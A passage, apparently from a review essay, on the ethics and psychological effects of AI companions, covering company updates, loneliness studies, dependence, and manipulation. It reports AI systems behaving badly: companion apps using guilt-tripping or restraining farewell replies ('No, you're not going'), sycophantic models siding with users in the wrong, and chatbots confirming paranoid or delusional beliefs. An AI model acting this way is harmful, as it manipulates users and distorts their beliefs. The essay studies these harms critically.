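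Barring distressed people altogether would be harsh, since they are among those most likely to turn to AI for support. Users could instead give the app instructions while they are well, such as whom it should suggest they call when they are distressed. Philosophers call this a *Ulysses contract*, after the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Zhao and Lin reject using these contracts to overrule a competent person who has changed her mind. But a suicidal crisis puts her competence in doubt, so her earlier instructions deserve more weight.

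### When the company changes the companion

In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom felt rejected by their partner. Even if the terms of service allowed the change, it would be strange to say that these users had consented to a sudden loss of intimacy with their companion.

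Volunteers in trials of brain implants often sign a form agreeing that a surgeon will remove the device when the study ends. Zhao and Lin separate two questions about this agreement: whether the volunteers understood and freely accepted it at the time, and whether it still justifies removal years later, when the implant has become part of how they act. For example, one user of a brain-controlled robotic arm stopped saying that she moved the robotic arm and began to say "I moved my arm". Zhao and Lin think a volunteer's agreement can be informed and free when she signs but no longer justify removal years later, because a competent patient who has changed her mind is no less autonomous than she was when she signed.

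Patient R's years of distress after losing her implant show what may be at stake. AI companions are a weaker case, because Zhao and Lin's argument depends on several features together, including a direct connection to the nervous system, and a person who loses a chatbot does not lose the use of an arm. But their distinction still applies. Accepting the terms may settle that the company can lawfully update the product, but not how suddenly it may change it for someone who has come to rely on it.

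### Unilateral relationship revision power

Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that the wrong begins before any update to the companion. The company decides how the companion behaves but is never part of the conversation, which makes it a third party to what seems to be a relationship between two.

Lange sets out three conditions that the norms of personal relationships presuppose:

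- *Independence*: what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, and no outsider specifies it.
- *Non-control*: no outsider can alter at will how either party behaves in it.
- *Non-substitutability*: no outsider can replace one of the parties while the relationship formally goes on.

Two friends meet all three conditions. So do a child and a nanny, because although the parents can set the nanny's hours and ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, they cannot change her temperament. A user and an AI companion meet none of them. The company can therefore change how the companion treats the user, and the user cannot hold the company to account within the relationship. Lange calls this *unilateral relationship revision power*.

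According to Lange, it is wrong to combine this power with a design that encourages people to expect commitment. The power alone is not wrong, since a novelist has it over characters whom readers love. The argument starts from a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and then says that she never promised anything. She has acquired obligations by inviting the client to rely on her, and so has her firm if it scripted the whole performance. Lange considers it a further wrong to create expectations that an arrangement cannot support, even if the firm pays fair compensation whenever it disappoints them. The wrong is *pro tanto*, meaning that strong enough reasons can outweigh it.

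Three consequences follow for users. The companion expresses care, but nobody in the conversation is bound by it. The user confides secrets, but the company that controls what happens to those secrets is not there to answer for it. If an update changes the companion for the worse, nobody in the relationship can apologise, and the company would be making another product decision, not apologising, if it reversed the update.

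In Lange's view, consent does not solve this problem. Terms of service inform a customer about a product, but they don't cancel the expectations that months of warm replies create, just as a disclaimer in the adviser's contract would not cancel what her conduct had led the client to expect. Knowing that they are talking to an AI doesn't help users either, because the companion is designed to keep that knowledge in the background.

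This last step is the most doubtful. Lange's argument requires the user's expectations to be warranted, and a person who fully understands that the company could rewrite her companion tomorrow has little reason to expect it to stay the same, however strongly she feels that it will. Her complaint would then be that the company exploited a feeling she could not easily help, which is closer to manipulation than to a broken commitment. Lange's argument is stronger when the companion says "I'll always be here for you" and the company has no intention of honoring that.

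Lange's remedies include independent review of updates, limits on making money from intimate disclosures, exportable chat histories, and notice of personality changes with a period in which users can opt out. But requiring notice could sometimes do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it flatter users and validate harmful ideas, then withdrew the update within days. OpenAI used the same control over the model to cause the problem and to fix it. A compulsory notice period would have kept people on the flattering version for longer, so urgent safety fixes would need an exception.

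### Grief over Replika and GPT-4o

The best evidence of how such changes affect people comes from a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, which Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the thirty days before and after a major update to each. Replika's update removed erotic role-play, and ChatGPT's, in August 2025, introduced GPT-5, which users found colder than GPT-4o.

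The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss became more common too, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

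These figures measure language and are not diagnoses. People who post on such forums are likely to be heavy users, and an unpopular update may bring out people who would not otherwise have posted. De Freitas does not think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security. The danger is that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company later does.

Users of GPT-4o also protested, under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI had removed the model when it launched GPT-5, restored it after complaints, and then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone. The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give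 plenty of notice. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% dependence on it for work or other tasks. Besides grief, many users expressed anger at how OpenAI had made the change. One compared the company to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away the plate, and another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

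Posts that complained of lost choice used the language of rights more often than other posts (27.7% against 14.9%), but they were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The difference in rights language may partly reflect vocabulary, since people who write about choice tend to write about rights as well, and the posts came from only 381 accounts. Still, these users were claiming cognitive liberty, whether or not they knew the term, against a company that had taken a companion away.

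The protesters' demand that OpenAI keep the model would be hard to grant as a general right, because companies would have to run every old model for as long as anyone loved it, including models that had harmed other users. People can more reasonably ask for a decent ending. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) finds that no platform has deliberately designed one. A forum summary, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, lists the paper's recommendations, including a gradual "sunset mode", a readable copy of the chats and a clear statement of whether the change is permanent.

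### Does psychological continuity name the wrong?

The right to psychological continuity, as Ienca and Andorno meant it, protects a person's sense of their own identity. Many users said that a change of identity hurt them, but they were describing the companion's identity. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one of Lai's users wrote. People who mourn a companion usually remain the same people, even when they are miserable, so in most cases these companies probably did not infringe this right.

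There may be exceptions. Someone who had planned their days and thought through every decision with a companion for years might feel, after losing it, that they no longer knew how to be themselves. Patients who lose brain implants sometimes report something similar, including feeling unreal. But *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* notes that there are no standard criteria for assessing psychological continuity. A regulator would therefore struggle to tell such a user from one who was simply heartbroken.

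The right to mental integrity applies more clearly to a companion's influence during use than to the loss of the companion. A companion that slowly changed what its user cared about, without the user noticing, would threaten the user's own continuity, even though it might never cause grief. When a company abruptly withdraws a companion, mental integrity covers the user's distress, and Lange's argument about reliance explains why the company owed its users more care than the terms of service required.

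## Do AI companions make people lonelier or emotionally dependent?

Suppose the songwriter is lonelier after a year with her companion. The companion may have taken up evenings she used to spend with friends, or she may have downloaded the app because her friends moved away. The cause matters because an influence that leaves someone worse off is harder to justify, but she may not know which explanation is right. Researchers have tried to separate the two by randomly assigning people to use chatbots for a few weeks and by following existing users for a year.

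Many of these studies use a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. They often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.8 SD is a large one.

### Relief after a conversation

Talking to an AI companion makes people feel less lonely straight afterwards. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to spend fifteen minutes chatting with an AI companion or another person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 0.25 SD among those who talked to the companion and by 0.24 SD among those who talked to a person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became slightly lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people assigned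 to the companion and 46 to a person.

In a longer experiment, 314 people chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only filled in the questionnaire. Loneliness fell after every session, by 0.20 SD on average. The difference between the groups did not grow over the week, which suggests that the relief did not build up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

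Warmth seems to make the difference. In another of the 2024 experiments, 1,381 people used one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 0.30 SD and a businesslike assistant by 0.07 SD. A bot that could only do arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion did not reduce it. People who talked to the companion also felt more "heard", with an average score of 71 out of 100, compared with 25 for those who talked to the assistant.

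Feeling less lonely for an evening is worthwhile, even if the loneliness returns the next day. But relief that wears off overnight also gives people a reason to come back every evening, so these results are equally consistent with the hopes and the worries about AI companions.

### Effects over several weeks

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested whether two weeks of daily conversations reduced loneliness among 296 first-semester students. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to be an ideally supportive friend, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but chatting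 with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. De Freitas fairly objects to the comparison because the paired students had briefly met face to face beforehand and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. It is also possible that texting a fellow student helps because the student might become a friend, which Sam could not do even with a good memory.

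In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", which the researchers measured with questions about belonging and relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

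Replika may still have an effect, because a study with 155 people will usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. The immediate relief in the earlier experiments was only around half that.

Self-reports from the Replika group were more positive. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score significantly higher on social health. They may have noticed something the questionnaire didn't detect, or been wrong about their own social lives.

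A much larger experiment found harm. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a working paper from the research network CESifo, whose researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the other half lived as normal. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and somewhat more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggests that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out.

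An experiment with more than 12,000 people can detect differences as small as about 0.05 standard deviations, so the French result and the Replika result can both be right. The French experiment is also the best evidence so far for *social displacement*, which means spending time with a system instead of with other people. Because the researchers randomly chose who would chat, loneliness at the start cannot explain why the chatbot group saw less of their friends.

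*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 306 people who were asked to give up AI for two weeks with 319 who were asked to give it up for a single day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group (β = −0.099), and social interaction rose. The participants had been using AI for all kinds of purposes, so the result is not specifically about companions. People who give something up for a study may also make a special effort to see their friends.

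### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Companies that make AI companions also need to know which features cause problems. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They varied whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether the conversations were personal. The revised version of the paper reports that neither had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use, though an earlier version had reported differences between the conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the results don't show whether they would have been better off without it.

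In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly they steered a chatbot towards forming a relationship with its user. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. The warmer ones joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had human experiences and gradually disclosed more about "themselves". Each of the 2,028 UK adults in the trial talked to one version about either emotional topics or politics, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

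Kirk and colleagues looked for a gap between *liking* and *wanting*. People usually want what they enjoy, but someone who is becoming dependent may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

In the first session, people rated the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging (out of 100) than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People's liking for the relationship-seeking versions had faded, but their wanting did not fade in the same way. People who used these versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month in every group, even as people felt less understood.

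At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues also offered participants extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% of those who had talked to it for a month accepted. They were about twice as likely to accept as people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. Some of this may be politeness, but politeness alone would not explain why goodbyes were more common after a month of conversations.

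Despite this attachment, the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The difference was very small (0.06 SD), but it is surprising that talking about one's troubles every day did not help more than talking about policy.

Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were not far below this peak. A company that used user ratings to choose a personality could easily end up at that peak, especially if it collected the ratings after a single conversation, before the appeal had worn off.

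The trial's most striking result, that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, may not show dependence. The paper describes this pattern as signals of dependency formation, but Kirk and colleagues sorted everyone into four groups by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and random drift in the ratings would have put about a quarter of people in each. A second problem is that "wanting" here means sadness that conversations were ending. That sadness rose mostly in the last week, when the study itself was about to end, and people can be sad that something is ending without being dependent on it.

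The comparison between versions is more informative because random drift affects them all alike. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the dependency pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, one more person showed it for every 11. So a chatbot's design can make people want it at least mildly more without making them like it more, and designers can strengthen or weaken this effect.

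### Studies that follow users for a year

Four weeks may be too short for an AI companion to change someone's social life. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. Their findings depended on how they measured loneliness.

When Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation, they found that people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Folk and Dunn suspect that easy but shallow conversations with AI crowd out more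 rewarding ones with people. That would explain the first result but not the second. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of Character.AI users by Diyi Yang's group at Stanford, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Users who had small social networks and sought emotional support from companions reported lower well-being. The study compared different people at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether confiding in a companion made people unhappy or unhappy people confided more.

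*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 chatbot users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how much people used chatbots for companionship, how much they confided in them, and how far chatbots had become part of their daily lives. Users who scored highly on any of these measures at the start tended to score highly again a year later, and those who did reported lower well-being.

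The effects were tiny, too small for anyone to notice in themselves. Zhang and colleagues report indirect effects, which are calculated by multiplying the effects at each step between a cause and an outcome. Users whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intense spent 0.17 SD less time with other people in person, and each additional SD of time with other people was associated with well-being about 0.14 SD higher. This gives an indirect effect on well-being of about −0.02 SD through lost time with other people. Being highly engaged at the start had an indirect effect of between −0.02 and −0.03 SD through still being engaged a year later.

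Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person interaction "mainly" explains why engaged users were less happy, but their estimates don't really support this. After they accounted for in-person time, a link of −0.05 to −0.06 between chatbot use and well-being remained, more than twice the size of the part that lower in-person interaction explained. The remaining link was not statistically significant, so it could be zero, but it could also make up most of the overall link.

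### Why the experiments and surveys disagree

Short experiments have found relief, no effect or a modest harm, depending on the comparison, while the long surveys consistently link heavy use to feeling worse. Differences in the amount of use could explain much of the disagreement. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to the AI for at most three and a half hours over a month. The 467 social users of AI in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) spent an average of five and a half hours a week with their companions and had typically had them for more than a year. If companions harm people slowly or only with heavy use, a month of short chats would not reveal it.

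Some people use chatbots far more than ten minutes a day. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT used automated tools to analyze more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. An experiment that recruits ordinary adults and assigns them ten minutes a day will include very few of these heavy users.

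Heavy users also differ from other people before they start using chatbots. Folk and Dunn found that feeling disconnected led people to use chatbots more, so heavy users would tend to look lonely even if chatbots had no effect on them. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the conditions the researchers assigned made no significant difference, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse. Either the extra use harmed them or people who were already struggling used it more, and we can't tell which from the trial.

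Experiments have the opposite problem, since they recruit people who might never have chosen to confide in a chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial in which some people had to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT and others could discuss whatever they liked. About 43% of the assigned personal conversations involved emotional support, compared with under 10% of those in the other group. The trial found that the support was better only for people who chose it, but that it shifted preferences even among those who did not. The French experiment may therefore show what would happen if everyone were assigned a chatbot, and people who seek out a companion themselves could get more from it.

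Dropout is another problem, mainly for the long surveys. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, largely because many had left the platform used to recruit them. Those who came back had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively. The researchers corrected for such differences statistically, but only for those they had measured. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 23% of the companion group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. If the people who left were the ones who got nothing out of the chats, the companion would look better than it was, but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

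The hardest problem to correct is that Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with well-being and current chatbot use. Their data would look the same whether a user neglected her friends for a chatbot and became unhappy, or fell out with her friends, became unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to survey people at least three times and check whether chatbot use rose before time with other people fell. The French experiment avoids this problem by randomising, so it is stronger evidence on displacement than the year-long surveys, even though it lasted only four weeks.

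### Attachment, dependence or addiction?

Researchers also disagree about what to call a strong bond with a companion. De Freitas argues it is attachment in the full psychological sense, the kind children have to their parents and adults to their partners. Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: people try to stay close to the other party, feel distress when separated, turn to them for comfort, and rely on them for the security to explore the rest of life.

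Replika users in one survey felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology in the survey, but less than the loss of a pet. De Freitas admits that the evidence is weakest for the fourth marker, a secure base for the rest of life.

On the other side, Impram, Szabo and colleagues (2026) reviewed twelve studies for *Addictive Behaviors Reports* and found no proof of true attachment or of a distinct addiction. Both sides can accept that users feel close to their companions and miss them, but they disagree about whether attachment requires more. Many users are attached if closeness, comfort and distress are enough, but nobody has yet shown that the bond usually helps people live the rest of their lives, as a stricter definition would require.

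Addiction is even harder to measure. The psychologist Mark Griffiths's model of behavioural addiction has six components: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, takes ever larger amounts to have the same effect, causes withdrawal symptoms, creates conflict, and draws them back after they quit. AI companions are designed to change people's moods, so anyone they comfort already shows one component. A user who often thinks about the companion and grieves when the company alters it may show two more. Most people in love would show about as many. Conflict with the rest of life and repeated failure to stop best distinguish addiction from affection, but short trials with volunteers seldom last long enough for researchers to observe either.

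The effects found in the trials don't look much like drug addiction. Larger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. They think the danger may be better described as displacement, in which heavy use crowds out healthier activities. In the two-week student experiment, too, those who had texted another student were the most likely to carry on afterwards, ahead of those who had used Sam, the ideal artificial friend.

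Emotional dependence falls between attachment and addiction. Studies often measure it through proxies that are easier to ask about, such as sadness when a conversation ends or wanting to discuss one's problems with the AI. Neither shows that someone would struggle without the AI. A better test would be to remove access to the companion for two weeks, as the deactivation experiment did with AI in general, and see how people who rely on it cope.

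Loneliness also can't be used as a measure of dependence. Sahandi and Banks sorted their 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds felt more strongly that the AI met their need for care and belonging, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. They also cite an earlier study by Liu and colleagues that sorted companion users into seven types, including the "fulfilled dependent". People who rely heavily on a companion can be reasonably content, and light users can be miserable.

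De Freitas suggests that people may also stay because they feel responsible for a companion that claims to need them, as they might for a child or a pet. Leaving would then mean abandoning the companion as well as losing a source of comfort. Most questionnaires ignore this motive. If De Freitas is right, researchers should ask users whether they feel guilty, as well as sad, about staying away. De Freitas predicts that this sense of responsibility helps explain why some users withdraw from other people, but this still needs testing.

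Under a mental integrity standard, dependence matters even if the user is not lonely, because someone who cannot comfortably leave a companion has less control over how it affects them. To investigate dependence, a regulator would only need to ask whether users have tried and failed to cut down, and what they have given up while using the companion. It would not have to decide whether the bond is true attachment or the habit is a true addiction.

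### Typical users and a vulnerable minority

An adult who chats with a companion for a few minutes most evenings will probably feel better for about an hour afterward. A month later, they will probably be about as lonely as they would have been without it, or very slightly lonelier. Effects this small could hardly count as significant mental interference, and they give little support to the claim that companions will cure loneliness.

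But average effects are poor evidence about rare cases. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, we would expect one or two such people among the 981 participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Even if ChatGPT had seriously harmed them, the averages would barely have changed. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about their own trial, which studied the general population under continuous monitoring. They accept that more vulnerable users may come to real harm.

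It is unclear which users are vulnerable. The Stanford finding about small social networks suggests that lonely people are, but in the Replika experiment, loneliness at the start did not predict how humanlike people found the chatbot, while an active wish for company did. Isolated people may also have the most to gain. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student experiment, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a companion might do more for an isolated elderly person. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

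These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider what the companion replaces. A student who stays in her room with a chatbot misses dinner with people who might have become her friends, while a housebound widower who talks to one may miss only television. A rule that treated them alike, such as a daily cap on use, would protect her but leave him with less company.

Mental integrity belongs to individuals, so a company cannot answer a dependent user's complaint by pointing out that its average customer is fine. One user's dependence also does not show that the company has interfered with everyone else's mind. But the company is better placed than any researcher to find the people at risk, because its records show who talks to the companion for six hours a day and whether they used to talk to it for only one hour.

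## Do emotionally influential systems manipulate users or distort their beliefs?

Someone who talks to an AI companion for six hours a day may like it, but the companion may also make it awkward to stop. Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, so it can reply before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. The more messages people had exchanged, the more likely they were to say goodbye.

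### Replies to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas and two colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user leaves. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, chatting with the companion for four exchanges and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times with each app and sorted the replies by hand.

Five of the apps used what the researchers call emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish never did it. Every chat was short and started afresh, so these rates seem to reflect how the apps treat new users, and long-term users may be treated differently.

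The researchers then tried five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion built for the study, sent a farewell, and received either a plain goodbye or a reply that used one of the tactics. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the goodbye |
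|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 |
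| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as before | 3% | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. The promise of "one more thing" worked best: people stayed 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a plain goodbye. It worked by making people curious. In a follow-up with 1,160 adults, it worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, and it did not make people expect more enjoyment from the rest of the conversation.

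The other tactics often made people angry, and some wrote back to complain. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a tactic. In three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. When a companion begged one person to stay, the person replied, "You take care of yourself too".

These experiments show that a single line can delay someone from leaving. They don't show that the line overcame a real decision to leave, because participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to. The delay was less than 90 seconds. It would matter more if it happened every night to someone who needed to sleep, but nobody in the study used the companion for more than one session.

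The most effective tactic, saying "one more thing" to give a departing user a reason to stay, is also the hardest to condemn, because a friend who remembers something at the door does the same. But if an app sends the line whether or not there is anything to add, the user stays for a reason that the company made up. This fits Noggle's account of manipulation as trickery.

Some manipulative messages may not drive customers away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The restraining message scored 74 out of 100, the neglected one 70, and a neutral reply 46. "One more thing" scored only 43, although people found it more manipulative than the neutral reply, so a company that tracked only cancellations would have no reason to drop it.

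Guilt explained none of the extra messages, so the experiment doesn't support De Freitas's idea that people stay because they feel responsible for the companion. But participants had used the companion for only fifteen minutes, and De Freitas predicts that clingy messages will work better on people who are attached to their companions.

### Flattering advice

A companion can also influence its user through *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The songwriter's companion is sycophantic about her songs, which does little harm. Sycophancy could do more harm if she asked whether she had been unfair to her sister.

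*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 language models on questions of this kind. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these.

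Strangers on Reddit are a harsh standard. The songwriter's best friend might take her side just as often, and nobody would accuse the friend of interfering with her mind. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o. Still, people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel often want an outside opinion, and may not realise that its answer is closer to what a loyal friend would say.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict. Because the experiments compared two kinds of reply, part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot persuading people they were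 wrong.

Advice in a neutral, machine-like tone convinced people as much as advice in a warm one, and telling them that it came from an AI did not make it less convincing. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. The songwriter knows that her companion praises everything, which may protect her a little.

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. These results do not show the "dependence" claimed in the title. Any good service can make people want to return after one pleasant conversation, and the experiments did not follow anyone for long enough to see whether they could do without the chatbots.

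The earlier version also suggests how sycophancy works. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. The user can still reason about such a reply, but may be missing the other person's side. This is a problem for any standard based only on whether an influence bypasses reasoning. Klenk's idea of manipulation as carelessness fits better, because a company that never checks whether its model's advice is fair does not seem to care what reasons users get.

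### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often chatbots distort people's beliefs in ordinary use, which experiments can't show. They used language models to sort 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week of December 2025, by how far each could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

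The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes confirming a user's delusion and making up information. In 0.048%, about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief.

Chatbots rarely invented false claims outright. More often, a user suggested that colleagues or the government were spying on them, the chatbot replied with something like "CONFIRMED", and the user built a larger theory on that reply. Some users then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most showed no regret.

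The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 8% had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. That 8% includes conversations in which people kept asking the chatbot whether they were in the wrong, or what to text someone they were dating. People often ask their friends for the same help, so the figure is not a rate of harm.

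The smaller figures are also less certain than they look. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Because the behaviour is so rare, a few mistaken ratings per thousand could change the result a lot. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since people who later realise they were misled seldom return to tell the chatbot. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they would have missed a belief that changed gradually over months.

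Users' ratings were little help in finding the problem. In a separate sample, conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. Ratings were lower than average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Users who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, but users who have come to believe, falsely, that their neighbours are spying on them may feel grateful.

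### Case reports of delusions

Doctors and journalists use the term "AI psychosis" for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse while someone is using a chatbot heavily. It is not a recognised diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that reports of such cases can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

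*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a thirteen-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot had told her that someone returned her romantic feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, both of which can affect the mind.

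*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose manic episode followed drug use. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The doctors did not consider the chatbot the main cause of his illness, but a patient is likely to be harder to treat when a chatbot is telling him that his doctors are wrong.

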